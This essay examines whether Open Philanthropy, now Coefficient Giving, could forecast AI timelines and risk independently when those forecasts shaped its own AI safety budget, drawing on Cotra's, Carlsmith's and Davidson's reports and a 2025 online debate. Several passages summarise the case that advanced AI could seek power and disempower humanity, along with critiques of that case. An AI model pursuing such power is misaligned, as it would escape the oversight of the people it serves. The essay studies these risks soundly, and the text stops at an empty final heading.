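# Independence Problems When an AI Safety Funder Produces the Forecasts Behind Its Own Priorities

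## The funder, its forecasts and what independence means

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is an American grantmaking organisation and a major funder of AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It also funds malaria prevention, housing reform, farm animal welfare and pandemic preparedness, so its leaders have to decide how much of its money should go to AI. That decision depends partly on when very powerful AI will arrive and how likely it is to lead to catastrophe, and nobody knows either. Between 2020 and 2023 Open Philanthropy's own researchers published long reports on both questions. Because these forecasts bore on the funder's own spending, people who follow the field disagree about how far to trust them.

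### Who gives the money and who recommends the grants

Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Stanford PACS's account of a conversation with Tuna. It relies on Coefficient Giving, whose staff compare causes, look for people to fund and recommend grants. The arrangement began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Open Philanthropy became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Tuna is chair of both Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving.

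The organisation has described its tie to the couple in two ways. In a progress report on 2024, Open Philanthropy called itself "independent from Good Ventures", largely because it had always hoped to work for many donors. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), Coefficient Giving's communications director wrote that for most of its history the organisation had operated "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures". Both descriptions can be true, because Open Philanthropy had its own leadership but received nearly all its money from one couple.

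That has started to change. When Coefficient Giving took its new name on 18 November 2025, it turned its programme areas into funds that other donors can join (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Donors besides Good Ventures had provided about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024. In 2025 it directed more than $1 billion, including over $200 million from those other donors, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, reported in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Grants for technical AI safety research rose from $46 million to $157 million in the same year. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that the organisation was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026.

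Donors' wishes, as well as forecasts, affect these sums. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced that commitments to GiveWell's global health recommendations had reached $4.5 billion for the three years from 2026, and attributed the increase mainly to Tuna and Moskovitz's wish to spend faster. Other donors can now back a single fund, and a staff member conceded in a forum post, *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, that this may cause the division of money across funds to drift from what the organisation itself thinks best.

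### The forecasts

Open Philanthropy used the name "worldview investigations" for its in-house research on broad questions such as the arrival date of powerful AI and the danger it poses. Four reports matter most, and a 2024 guide by Open Philanthropy to its staff's writing on AI describes each of them:

- Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" uses comparisons with biology, above all the human brain, to estimate how much computing power it would take to train an AI that can do the hardest human tasks, and then when a company or government could afford it.
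- Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report asks whether highly capable AI systems would seek power over humans, and how likely that is to end in existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.
- Tom Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth asks whether AI could lift economic growth in rich countries from about 2% a year to ten times that rate by 2100, and finds this plausible.
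- Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds estimates how long it would take to get from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them.

Cotra's median date for human-level AI was about thirty years away, and Carlsmith estimated the risk at about 5%. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky cites both figures in an online post and thinks the date was much too late and the risk much too low (Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*). A former researcher at CHAI, an AI safety group that Open Philanthropy funded, replied to Yudkowsky that other in-house reports had implied different dates. As the researcher recalled, another Davidson report from 2021, which extrapolated from the history of other technologies, implied a significantly later arrival than Cotra's, and the takeoff report implied an earlier one. Open Philanthropy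 denied in its guide that it had any "institutional view" on AI. Cotra, Carlsmith and Davidson all left during 2025, but Berger has since named rebuilding an AI research team as a possible priority for 2026, so in-house forecasting may return in some form.

### How a forecast bears on a budget

The clearest statement of the link predates all four reports. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) explained why Open Philanthropy, which Holden Karnofsky led, planned to make AI a major priority that year. Karnofsky defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He held with moderate confidence that the chance of it arriving within twenty years (by 2036) was at least 10%, and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more. He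 wrote that AI would probably remain a focus area without this view, but that the view was important if Open Philanthropy was to "prioritize the cause as highly as we're planning to". The forecast therefore helped to decide how much money AI got, but not whether it got any.

Karnofsky later kept to that figure in *Forecasting transformative AI*, on his personal blog Cold Takes. He put the probability of transformative AI at above 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

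Coefficient Giving judges a cause by its importance, how little money others already give it, and how much progress more money could buy, using all three as proxies for expected benefit per dollar. Estimates of AI risk affect the importance criterion, since a likelier catastrophe makes prevention worth more. But the organisation has no formula for turning a risk estimate into a budget. For goals such as lowering the odds of a global catastrophe, it considers formal cost-effectiveness calculations for individual grants less useful and relies more on qualitative comparison. This leaves room for judgement, but also makes it hard for outsiders to trace particular spending to a particular forecast.

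An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the rule a funder follows. Suppose a funder divides $100 million a year between AI safety and global health, and estimates a 10% risk of an AI catastrophe. Each cause has a weight for the good that money can do there. Health's weight is fixed at 40, while AI's is proportional to the risk estimate and equals 60 when the risk is 10%. The value of the next dollar in a cause is its weight divided by the money it already gets, so returns shrink as spending grows. The funder does the most good when the next dollar is worth the same in both causes, which happens when it splits the budget in proportion to the weights, with $60 million for AI safety and $40 million for health.

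Now a new report lowers the risk estimate fivefold, to 2%. AI's weight drops from 60 to 12 while the other weight stays at 40, so AI gets 12/52 of the budget, or about $23 million. The cut is deeper if returns shrink more slowly. If the value of the next dollar falls only with the square root of spending, the ratio between the two budgets depends on the square of the ratio between the weights. If the split again starts at 60 to 40, the same fivefold fall in the risk estimate cuts the budget ratio 25-fold, from 1.5 to 0.06, and leaves AI with about $6 million.

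A funder that practises worldview diversification behaves differently. It divides its money among several worldviews, which are broad sets of moral and factual assumptions, and causes compete only within each worldview's share. Suppose it reserves $60 million for a worldview that gives priority to preventing catastrophes and $40 million for one that gives priority to people alive today. If AI is the only cause in the catastrophe share, it keeps its $60 million despite the new report. If pandemic preparedness is also in that share, with a weight of only 3, AI's funding falls from about $57 million to $48 million. A cause with a higher weight would take more, and the funder could also use the new estimate to change the shares themselves.

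In practice, the organisation mixes the two approaches. Berger describes a tradition of trying to equalise the return on the last dollar "within and sometimes across cause areas", but the organisation says it still allocates money across multiple worldviews. He adds that some budget decisions between worldviews remain zero-sum. A forecast that halved the apparent risk would therefore probably have reduced the AI programmes' budget, though by less than the pure ranking rule implies.

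Timelines also affect the pace of spending, and reserved shares don't protect against that. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a funder has $1.2 billion for AI safety and wants to spend it before transformative AI arrives. It would spend $40 million a year if it expected thirty years and $120 million a year if it expected ten. In Open Philanthropy's progress report on 2024, Berger wrote that it was a "central (and open) question" whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster as timelines seemed to shorten. He added that the answer depended on whether good projects could absorb the money.

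The forecasts may have mattered less within the AI programme. The former CHAI researcher argued that they made little difference to grants for technical research. In his view, people who want to change the outcome mostly plan for early arrival and high risk anyway, because those are the situations they can most easily influence. If he is right, the forecasts affected how much money AI received more than which researchers got it.

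### Independence, accuracy, transparency and bias

Arguments about the funder's research often run four ideas together, and a point about one of them can pass for a point about another.

A forecast is independent, in the sense used here, when the people who choose the question, make the estimate and decide whether to publish it do not answer to anyone whose plans the result could upset. Open Philanthropy's independence from Good Ventures concerned who ran the organisation. Even with that independence, a researcher there could share managers with the colleagues whose grants a forecast might support or undermine.

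A forecaster with strong reasons to slant the answer may still come close to what actually happens. Berger calls Karnofsky's 2016 estimate "very prescient in hindsight", and the evidence of the past few years gives him a fair case. But the estimate's apparent accuracy tells us little about the conditions under which Karnofsky made it. A single outcome is also a weak test of a forecast. Suppose one forecaster gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and another gives it 50%. If it arrives, the result favours the second forecaster by five to one. If it does not, the result favours the first by only nine to five. Forecasts of existential catastrophe are even harder to test, since if one came true there might be nobody left to check it.

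Bias is a tendency to err in one direction, and money is only one of its sources. Karnofsky worried that AI researchers who answer surveys might expect the technology too soon because they are unusually enthusiastic about it, or too late because they overlook how fast their field is growing. Neither problem depends on who paid for the survey. An estimate can also be wrong without the forecaster being biased. The former CHAI researcher thinks Cotra's dates were too late mainly because her model left out how AI would speed up AI research before the transformative stage, and he credits Davidson's takeoff report, from the same organisation, with pointing that out.

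Transparency means letting outsiders see the evidence, the reasoning and the interests involved. Karnofsky disclosed that he had relied on many undocumented conversations, and that the three technical advisers he spoke to most were close friends, early in their careers, and not a representative sample. Readers can discount his estimate accordingly, but disclosure does not remove the friendships. Openness can even work against independence. The former CHAI researcher once asked someone from Open Philanthropy for a view and got no answer, because the funder did not want its grantees to fit their beliefs to its own. In its early years Open Philanthropy published notes from nearly every conversation it had with an expert, but it says the practice "didn't scale well". Stopping made its reasoning harder to inspect but did not change its financial relationships.

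### Personal and institutional conflicts of interest

A personal conflict of interest is a clash between a person's private interests and their duties. An analyst who owns shares in an AI company while estimating the danger of its products has one. A donor might have one too. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake in the AI company Anthropic into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", as Tuna told Forbes India's *Change agents*.

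An institutional conflict of interest is a clash between an organisation's own interests and the judgement it is asked to make. It can exist even when nobody involved stands to gain financially. Coefficient Giving counts its early funding of AI safety, which began in 2015, among its proudest achievements, and it employs specialists to continue that work. A finding in 2021 that the danger from AI was negligible would have embarrassed the organisation and left those specialists with less to do.

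Teams inside such an organisation may have competing interests. The AI and global health teams share some of their funding, so a lower estimate of AI risk could benefit the global health teams. Berger spent most of his career there on global health and says he was initially sceptical of the AI work. A critic who alleges an institutional conflict therefore has to show which interest influenced the forecast, and how.

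The two kinds of conflict also need different remedies. A person can sell shares, disclose a friendship or step out of a decision, but an organisation cannot step out of deciding its own budget. It can only hand the forecasting to outsiders or invite them to check it, and if it pays them, part of the problem remains because they depend on its money.

The dispute over Open Philanthropy's forecasts involves five issues. The funder chose the questions, which can favour some answers from the start. It also helped choose the reviewers and judges, including the outside experts who commented on Carlsmith's report. Its staff and donors had careers, friendships and investments in the field under study. Many of the outside forecasters who might have served as a check took its grants. Finally, people disagree about whether separating forecasting from grantmaking, as some have proposed, would improve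 the forecasts or only distance them from the decisions they are meant to inform.

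## The case for forecasting inside the funder

Defenders of Open Philanthropy's forecasts can concede that the researchers had a stake in the answer. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who disagreed with parts of the reports, granted that working at a big funder was a confounding factor, but thought it "second order" compared with the value of somebody publishing detailed reasoning. He was replying on the Effective Altruism Forum to Yudkowsky's post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. The post also ran on the discussion site LessWrong in December 2025, where several people who had worked at or near the funder answered it. The defence rests on four claims: a funder needs research aimed at its own decisions, it loses if that research is wrong, its total budget does not depend on AI, and publishing its reasoning lets others correct it.

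### Research aimed at a decision

Open Philanthropy had to divide its budget whether or not anyone knew when transformative AI would arrive. The former CHAI researcher argued in the LessWrong thread that inaction is also a choice, so a funder should act on the best information it has, even if that information is poor.

Karnofsky wanted a cruder forecast than an outsider would probably give, since an outsider asked when transformative AI will arrive will probably try to name a date. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky (2021) agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of Cotra's method, including that it leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter. A climate model tries to include every major influence and arrive at a particular temperature. Cotra's method could not pick out a year in that way, but he thought it could show which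 views were hard to defend. He could sympathise with people who put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 anywhere from 10% to 50%, or the chance by 2060 anywhere from 25% to 75%, and found it hard to see how anyone could go outside those ranges. That was enough for him to decide how seriously to take the possibility.

Supporters of in-house forecasting also argue that outsiders can tell whether a report is well reasoned, but only the people who set the budget know which finding would change it. This also bears on who should judge the funder's prize contests. Some support comes from *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, in which a forecaster ranked eighth on one platform complains that people start with forecasting and then look for decisions it might improve, when they should start with the problem. Research that begins with a budget decision avoids this fault.

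But a funder that needs a forecast doesn't have to produce it. Companies need accurate accounts and still hire outside auditors. Open Philanthropy could have written down which estimates would raise or cut its AI budget, then given the question to people with no part in that budget. Karnofsky's 2016 statement, which tied AI's high priority to a 10% chance within twenty years, already did part of this. In-house researchers do have the advantage of daily contact, which lets them notice when the decision itself has changed, though regular meetings could give outsiders some of that contact.

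Forecasting close to the decision also doesn't ensure that anyone uses the forecast. *Non-AI grantmakers should be pricing in AGI timelines more*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that work on causes outside catastrophic risk still mostly ignored the possibility that AI would change the facts it relied on. The post argued that anyone who gave transformative AI a 25–60% chance of arriving within five years should already be preparing those programmes for it.

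One participant in the LessWrong thread objected to the first step, from "the best argument available" to "an argument worth acting on". People can produce a shaky argument for almost any arrival date, so a shaky argument for 2050 is only weak evidence for that date. As an invented example, say the probability that somebody would produce such an argument is 90% if 2050 is right and 80% if it is wrong. The argument's appearance should then multiply the odds of 2050 by only 9/8. The former CHAI researcher accepted the logic but thought Cotra's method was better than a shaky argument. He gave it a "medium" probability of being a good general framework, but expected many of its details to change.

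People outside Open Philanthropy also made estimates. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in the Effective Altruism Forum thread that he had run an exercise in 2017 with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, in which each drew a probability curve for the arrival of human-level AI without seeing the others'. He listed eight median dates, which ranged from 2024 to 2079 and had a middle value of 2034, compared with Cotra's median of about 2050. However, Cotra's long report gave readers reasoning they could check, which a set of curves does not.

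### Decisions that do not need a date

Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, thinks critics attach too much weight to the forecasts. In the LessWrong thread, he rejected the idea that a bad prediction is enough to show a bad decision. He wrote that predicting anything well takes a lot of work, so he often tries to predict only as much as a good decision requires. He compared himself to a trader who cares a great deal about whether to buy or sell a stock and how to hedge the risk, but works much less hard on a full probability distribution for its future price.

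On this account, a chance of 10–50% by 2036 "felt like plenty to motivate urgent action", and a more exact figure would have added little. Karnofsky says he spent significant time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had ten years, five years or three, and checking that it was doing the most important things in each case. If a grant would be worthwhile whether AI arrives in five years or thirty, the funder can make it without settling which timeline is right.

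Another participant agreed with the former CHAI researcher that grantmakers planned for early and dangerous scenarios whatever the median forecast. This participant thought staff had directed most of the AI safety money at timelines shorter than thirty years and a risk above 10%. Many staff also apparently did not accept Cotra's median. The philosopher William MacAskill recalled in the Effective Altruism Forum thread that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than her report implied.

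Karnofsky also argues that Open Philanthropy could have had better forecasts and still made worse decisions. Many of the people who expected human-level AI soonest wanted it to put more into alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and less into policy. Some, as he remembers it, wanted the funder to treat the amount of money it gave away as a measure of success. He does not wish he had followed that advice more, even assuming human-level AI is only a year away.

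If Karnofsky is right, Cotra's median date mattered less than Yudkowsky's criticism implies. But Karnofsky is assessing his own decisions, and his argument mostly concerns which AI grants to make. A grant that works on both short and long timelines may still be a waste if AI poses little danger, since the money could have gone to malaria prevention. The choice between AI and other causes depended mostly on whether the chance of transformative AI was above the funder's 10% floor. An in-house researcher who put the chance below that floor would have challenged the whole priority, while raising the estimate from 20% to 40% would have challenged very little. Karnofsky's argument therefore makes independence less important when estimates are well above 10%, but just as important when they are close to it.

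Even the funder's own evidence left the bottom of the range open to dispute. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, collected Cotra's probabilities for transformative AI by 2036, which were 18% as her best guess, 45% on her aggressive assumptions and 2% on her conservative ones. Davidson's 2021 estimate for a related target, based on the history of other technologies, was 8%. Yet Karnofsky wrote in 2021 that he had little sympathy for estimates under 10%.

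The top of the range has held up worse. In the December 2025 thread, he put the chance of transformative AI by about 2031 above 50%, higher than he had thought anyone could reasonably claim for 2036. Four years of evidence may justify the change, and he left open how much of it he should have foreseen. He did say that Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had argued for shorter timelines, had been "more correct" in one of their exchanges.

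This conflicts somewhat with the argument for research aimed at decisions. The blogger Scott Alexander noted in *Biological Anchors* that Cotra called her report informal, although it ran to 169 pages and was likely to affect millions of dollars in funding. If Karnofsky needed only a wide range of timelines, Open Philanthropy could perhaps have bought one from outside for less. The best reply is that Karnofsky could not have known in advance which range to trust. He said in 2021 that his beliefs about timelines rested largely on Cotra's analysis.

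### What the funder loses by being wrong

Open Philanthropy exists to do good with its money, and it does less good if it is wrong about AI. If it spends too much on AI safety, people it could have saved will die of malaria, and if it spends too little, it may fail to prevent a catastrophe. A consultant who is paid whether or not the forecast proves right has much less reason to get it right.

This argument is sound about motives, but it depends on the funder being able to find out when its forecasts are wrong. A trader who misjudges a stock sees the loss in the account. A funder that overestimates the danger from AI gets no such signal, because if no catastrophe happens, its staff can reasonably wonder whether their grants helped prevent it. The people who would otherwise have received the money don't know that they lost it. Staff feel the consequences of changing course much sooner, through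 awkward conversations with grantees or a smaller programme.

In his exchange with Cotton-Barratt, Yudkowsky accepted that Open Philanthropy's people were earnest, but he called their beliefs about timelines "ultimately self-serving" and said they had underestimated how hard it is to keep one's beliefs from drifting towards what pleases funders and friends. His view of the dates is open to dispute, but his point about earnestness is harder to dismiss, because researchers who sincerely want to be right have a reason to look for bias but don't thereby know where it is.

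### Whose budget depends on AI

A company that sells AI safety tools has a reason to exaggerate the danger, because it would shrink if customers stopped worrying. But Good Ventures gave to many causes, so a lower estimate of AI risk would have left more money for the others. Open Philanthropy's leaders could therefore, in principle, have welcomed either a high or a low estimate.

The AI team's share of the budget, however, did depend on the estimate. Open Philanthropy itself has warned outsiders against treating it as a "unitary agent", since it deliberately hires people with different worldviews to work on different causes and then has to find compromises between them. If so, the whole organisation's ability to accept either answer calmly is no evidence that each team could. This doesn't show that Cotra, Carlsmith or Davidson felt any pressure from the colleagues who made AI grants, but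 a defence based on the total budget cannot rule it out.

The argument is also weaker now that other donors can back a single fund. A donor who gives to the AI fund out of fear of AI and later reads a much lower estimate of the risk may stop giving to the organisation altogether. The more such donors give, the more the total budget depends on the forecasts.

### Leaving criminal justice reform

Open Philanthropy has given up one of its own priorities, and how it did so is some evidence of how it would treat an unwelcome finding about AI. Early in its history, it started a programme on criminal justice reform in the United States, led by the first programme officer it hired. At the end of 2021, it spun the work off into a separate organisation, Just Impact, and gave it starting funds.

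Nuño Sempere argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that Open Philanthropy's exit from criminal justice reform had been slow and expensive. By his count, about $100 million of the $200 million it gave to the cause came after it published "GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat" in 2019. He saw spikes in grants in 2019 and 2021, either of which could have been a parting gift, and the pattern made him suspect a less innocent explanation than a planned exit.

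Open Philanthropy replied that the 2019 spike came from the way it records grants. If it promises a grantee $3 million a year for three years, the whole $9 million appears under the first year. The programme's actual budget was steady at about $25 million a year from 2017 to 2021, and it spent $24 million in 2019. The reply explains the timing of the grants less well. Sempere accepted the mechanism but still wanted to know why so many multi-year grants came in 2019, when earlier grants in the area had not been so heavily weighted towards the first year.

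Open Philanthropy also defended leaving slowly. Some grantees had turned down larger grants because they feared that a sudden change of priorities would force them to lay off staff, and good programme officers might refuse a job that could disappear. It acknowledged that leaving slowly meant continuing to spend "below the bar", on grants that do less good per dollar than it normally requires. It conceded that it might have earned the same trust with less money and more staff time, but it was short of staff time.

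By the funder's own figures, the programme spent roughly $60 million between mid-2019 and the end of 2021, not counting the starting funds for Just Impact. Open Philanthropy did abandon a priority, which shows that it can, but it took more than two years after its own post to do so. Part of its case for the starting funds was that Just Impact could raise more money from others, which could lift a grant from below the bar to above it. That may be true, but the argument would also appeal to people reluctant to leave a cause. One commenter suggested that some staff might have made weaker grants out of political or public relations motives they were not aware of.

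Leaving AI would probably be harder for Open Philanthropy than leaving criminal justice reform was. Criminal justice reform had to compete with health charities whose results are comparatively easy to measure, while no comparable evidence could settle a dispute about existential catastrophe. The AI programme is also larger, and many more people rely on it. Open Philanthropy later announced that it expected to stay in two newer areas, South Asian air quality and global aid policy, for at least five years. Such promises protect grantees but limit how quickly the funder can move money in response to new research.

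### Publishing as a check

Open Philanthropy published the reasoning and probabilities in its long reports, so critics could dispute specific claims. The red-team review compared Karnofsky's summaries with the underlying reports and found that the two agreed to one significant digit. Kokotajlo went through Cotra's spreadsheet, changed each input he thought was wrong, and recalls getting a median of about 2030. He says his later work builds on hers.

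Yudkowsky objected to the method, arguing that if the same spreadsheet can yield 2030 or 2050, people are picking inputs to fit what they already believe. Kokotajlo answered that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions. They could have this argument only because Cotra had shown her inputs. Karnofsky complained that Yudkowsky's public statements implied short timelines but were vague and hard to interpret, which makes them hard to correct in the same way.

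Publishing a forecast does not oblige the funder to accept corrections. Yudkowsky believes that his long critique of Cotra's method had roughly no effect on Open Philanthropy. Cotra later moved her median earlier, to about 2040, but Karnofsky credited Kokotajlo years after the exchange, when the funder had already made many of the grants in question.

Publishing careful work is also slow. According to a participant who helped build Davidson's takeoff model, the basic argument was in a spreadsheet by December 2021. Davidson then spent a year adding features, answering feedback and testing the results, and the report came out two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The former CHAI researcher finds it implausible that Open Philanthropy held back a finding of short timelines until it was respectable, because a large organisation could hardly have reversed its policy and polished the report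 in two months. The participant also says the model was nearly final well before ChatGPT. Even so, for about a year some people at the funder knew of an argument for faster progress that the public could not examine.

Some views never reached the public. One participant in the LessWrong thread remembered a private talk in 2018 by two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy on AI. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared that saying so openly would convince others that AI was important without convincing them that it was dangerous. Their reason may have been good, but the confidentiality kept outsiders from challenging views that may have reached the people deciding on grants.

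## Two opposite charges of bias

Critics of Open Philanthropy's forecasts mostly agree that its position distorted them, but disagree about the direction. Some think a funder with a large AI programme was bound to find AI dangerous and close at hand. Others think a funder worried about its reputation played the danger down by settling on dates and risks that sounded moderate. Both groups are criticising the same handful of reports, and both can explain how sincere people would have got the answer wrong.

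### The charge of alarm

This charge doesn't require anyone to exaggerate on purpose. People who choose to work on AI risk mostly already think it is serious, and that alone can push a team's estimates up. Imagine 100 analysts, of whom 20 put the risk of an AI catastrophe above 10% and 80 put it near 1%. If half of the worried analysts want a job in the field and only one in forty of the others does, the field gets ten worried people and two unworried ones. All twelve may be honest and careful, but an estimate from one of them, picked at random, will probably be higher than one from a random member of the original hundred.

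The order of events also supports the critics. Open Philanthropy decided to make AI a major priority in 2016, four years before Cotra's report, so its researchers were studying a question their employer had already acted on.

*Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) invited essays that might change the funder's mind. The philosopher David Thorstad commented that Open Philanthropy had "quite strong and niche views" about AI, as did effective altruists, members of the movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. He cited a growing consensus among social scientists that homogeneous groups tend towards groupthink and extremism, especially when their members select themselves and talk mostly online. Jason Schukraft, who helped to run the contest, replied that he also worried about groupthink.

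Thorstad also thinks the estimates are too high, and has written a blog series on exaggerated risks. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) examines the kind of argument that Carlsmith's report relies on. The argument starts from the instrumental convergence thesis, the idea that agents with very different goals would find many of the same means useful, above all power. Thorstad argues that none of the leading defences of this thesis establishes a version strong enough to show that AI systems would seek so much power that they disempower humanity, even if power is useful for many goals.

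If Thorstad is right, he has found an error, but an error alone is not evidence of bias. Carlsmith estimated the risk at about 5%, so he plainly didn't regard the argument as proven. Thorstad's point about homogeneous groups would link the error to bias by explaining why people at the funder found a weak argument persuasive. But it would explain any other view the group shared equally well, including a mistaken belief that AI was far away. In *New blog*, Thorstad disclosed that he had spent several years at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, and had consulted for Open Philanthropy. Those ties to the community gave him some reason to be gentle, which if anything makes his criticism more credible.

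Some AI researchers have made a similar complaint about a poll of 2,778 of their colleagues, which they worried leaned towards alarm, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts, which ran the poll, had received part of its funding from Open Philanthropy.

The charge is blunter in politics. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser, argued on X in November 2025 that public distrust of AI was manufactured. He relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture. She has documented hundreds of groups that campaign for strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it, and traces much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. She estimates that these donors have put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI. According to Fortune, she named Open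 Philanthropy as "by far" the largest of them, and the organisation pushed back.

In 2026 the New York Post publicised a report by the Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group, that put Coefficient Giving at the centre of a donor network that had spent $5.9 billion. The commentary *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the newspaper's account deceptive. A total like that is of little use for judging spending on AI unless it excludes everything else the donors fund.

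Even if the sums are right, Sacks's argument is about public opinion, and money can spread a message without having shaped the research behind it. Worry about AI also extends beyond people who read the funder's reports. One commenter on the contest announcement cited a Monmouth University poll from early 2023 in which 55% of Americans were at least somewhat worried that AI could one day threaten the human race. Sacks has his own stake in the debate, since he backs Innovation Council Action, a group that plans to score lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores in elections, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That doesn't make Weiss-Blatt's figures wrong, but it is the kind of interest that Sacks objects to in others.

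### The charge of respectability

Yudkowsky believes that Open Philanthropy erred in the other direction. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he argued that estimates of about thirty years to human-level AI and a risk of 5–10% determined its funding, and that the organisation promoted them "at the expense of saner beliefs". He recalled staff telling him in person that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports represented the funder's outlook, and that the same outlook would determine whether it funded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI risk organisation he co-founded.

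On this account, the funder wanted to look daring while holding opinions that would not embarrass it. He compared its reports to a passenger in an expensive suit on a sinking ship. While someone else tries to get everyone into the lifeboats, this passenger stands up and announces a 10% chance that the ship will take on enough water to sink within a week. The estimate persuades people to stay in their seats, though it may sound like a warning. He therefore considered Karnofsky's public 10% by 2036 an example of the harm rather than a defence.

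Participants in the thread offered some support. One recalled Open Philanthropy's own account of a grant to MIRI as saying that the sum could have been anywhere from $0.5 million to $1.5 million and that the funder chose the lowest figure for the signal it would send. The same participant had heard that academics dismissed MIRI's staff as cranks and that Open Philanthropy feared being too close to MIRI would hurt its credibility. Yudkowsky also pointed to the winners of the 2023 essay contest, who he says all argued for longer timelines or lower risk. A cynic could add that Davidson's faster takeoff estimate appeared just after ChatGPT.

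Donors could apply the same pressure. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI policy at Open Philanthropy and posts as lukeprog, acknowledged that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy work. A critic replied that Open Philanthropy would be worst at judging cost-effectiveness wherever Good Ventures had strong views about reputation, because the two organisations could not sustain a disagreement for long. This is plausible, but it concerns the value of grants rather than when AI will arrive. Muehlhauser answered that his team had searched for right-of-centre projects for years and lacked good projects rather than money.

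### What controlled the funding

Yudkowsky said he would change his mind if shown evidence that people with more urgent views had power over substantial sums before ChatGPT. Lively internal debate and forum posts by mid-level staff would not count.

The former CHAI researcher (Rohin Shah, judging by a 2019 interview he cites as his own) accepted much of the premise. If he had to attribute beliefs to Open Philanthropy as an organisation around 2020, he would choose a median of about thirty years and a risk of about 10%. But he didn't recall it doing anything mainly to promote those numbers, and he thought it published the reports so that others could discuss them. He agreed that some people deferred to the funder too much, and put this down more to its reputation for careful thinking than to its money.

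The participant who said that most of the AI safety money went to shorter timelines and higher risks gave two reasons. Many staff believed that AI would arrive within thirty years and that the risk exceeded 10%. Many also agreed with Shah that early, dangerous scenarios were easier to influence, which would be a reason to favour those scenarios even if staff thought them unlikely. For example, a grantmaker might give early, dangerous AI a 20% chance and slower, safer AI an 80% chance, but expect a grant to do five times as much good in the early case. The early case would then account for about 56% of the grant's expected benefit.

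This reply seriously weakens Yudkowsky's claim about dates. In his 2016 statement, Karnofsky had tied AI's priority to its possible arrival within twenty years, so the possibility of arrival much sooner than thirty years was influencing the budget long before ChatGPT. The participant also rejected the comparison with the ship, because the person in the suit was among the few already preparing for the ship to sink early.

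The claim about risk is harder to settle. The participant believed the same pattern held for risk but conceded that the reply contained no evidence for it. "Above 10%" also covers very different positions. Somebody who puts the risk at 15% may want to fund technical research and sensible policy, while somebody who puts it at 95% may think the only useful project is to stop AI development. Funding aimed at the first position is not evidence that people with the second had any influence. Yudkowsky argued that if a funder tells researchers that AI is probably far off and probably survivable, and offers money "just in case", it will get papers that do more harm than good. The participant called this a poor model of the staff's attitudes. Shah did not remember many public communication projects that were ready for funding in 2020, so a funder with Yudkowsky's views might not have spent very differently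 then.

Everyone who defended the funder in this exchange was recalling events from years earlier, and some had worked with it or taken its money. Nobody produced a list of grants with the timelines and risk estimates behind each one, which a proper answer to Yudkowsky's question would require.

### What each charge would lead one to expect

People can roughly test each explanation by comparing a group's published estimates with its members' private ones and with those of outsiders. If the group sincerely shares an exaggerated worry, its published estimates should be higher than outsiders' but similar to its members' private ones. If it values respectability, it should publish lower estimates than its members give in private. Independent forecasters may also differ from outsiders, but what they publish should not consistently differ from what they believe.

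| Explanation | Published estimates compared with outsiders' | Published estimates compared with staff's private ones | Later revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias towards alarm | Higher risk, earlier dates | About the same | Slow to fall after reassuring evidence |
| Bias towards respectability | Near the mainstream, calmer than the most worried outsiders | Calmer | Towards urgency, once urgency is acceptable |
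| Independence | Different in either direction, for reasons of evidence or method | No steady gap | In no direction that anyone could have predicted |

The last column follows from a basic rule of probability. Someone who expects to raise an estimate next year should raise it now. If a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance and knows that next year's news will move the figure to either 60% or 10%, the forecast is consistent only if the upward move has a one in five chance, because a fifth of 60% plus four fifths of 10% is 20%. So even an unbiased forecaster will sometimes make a large upward revision, and one such revision is weak evidence of bias. Several by different people would be stronger evidence, provided they weren't all reacting to the same news.

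### Comparing the estimates

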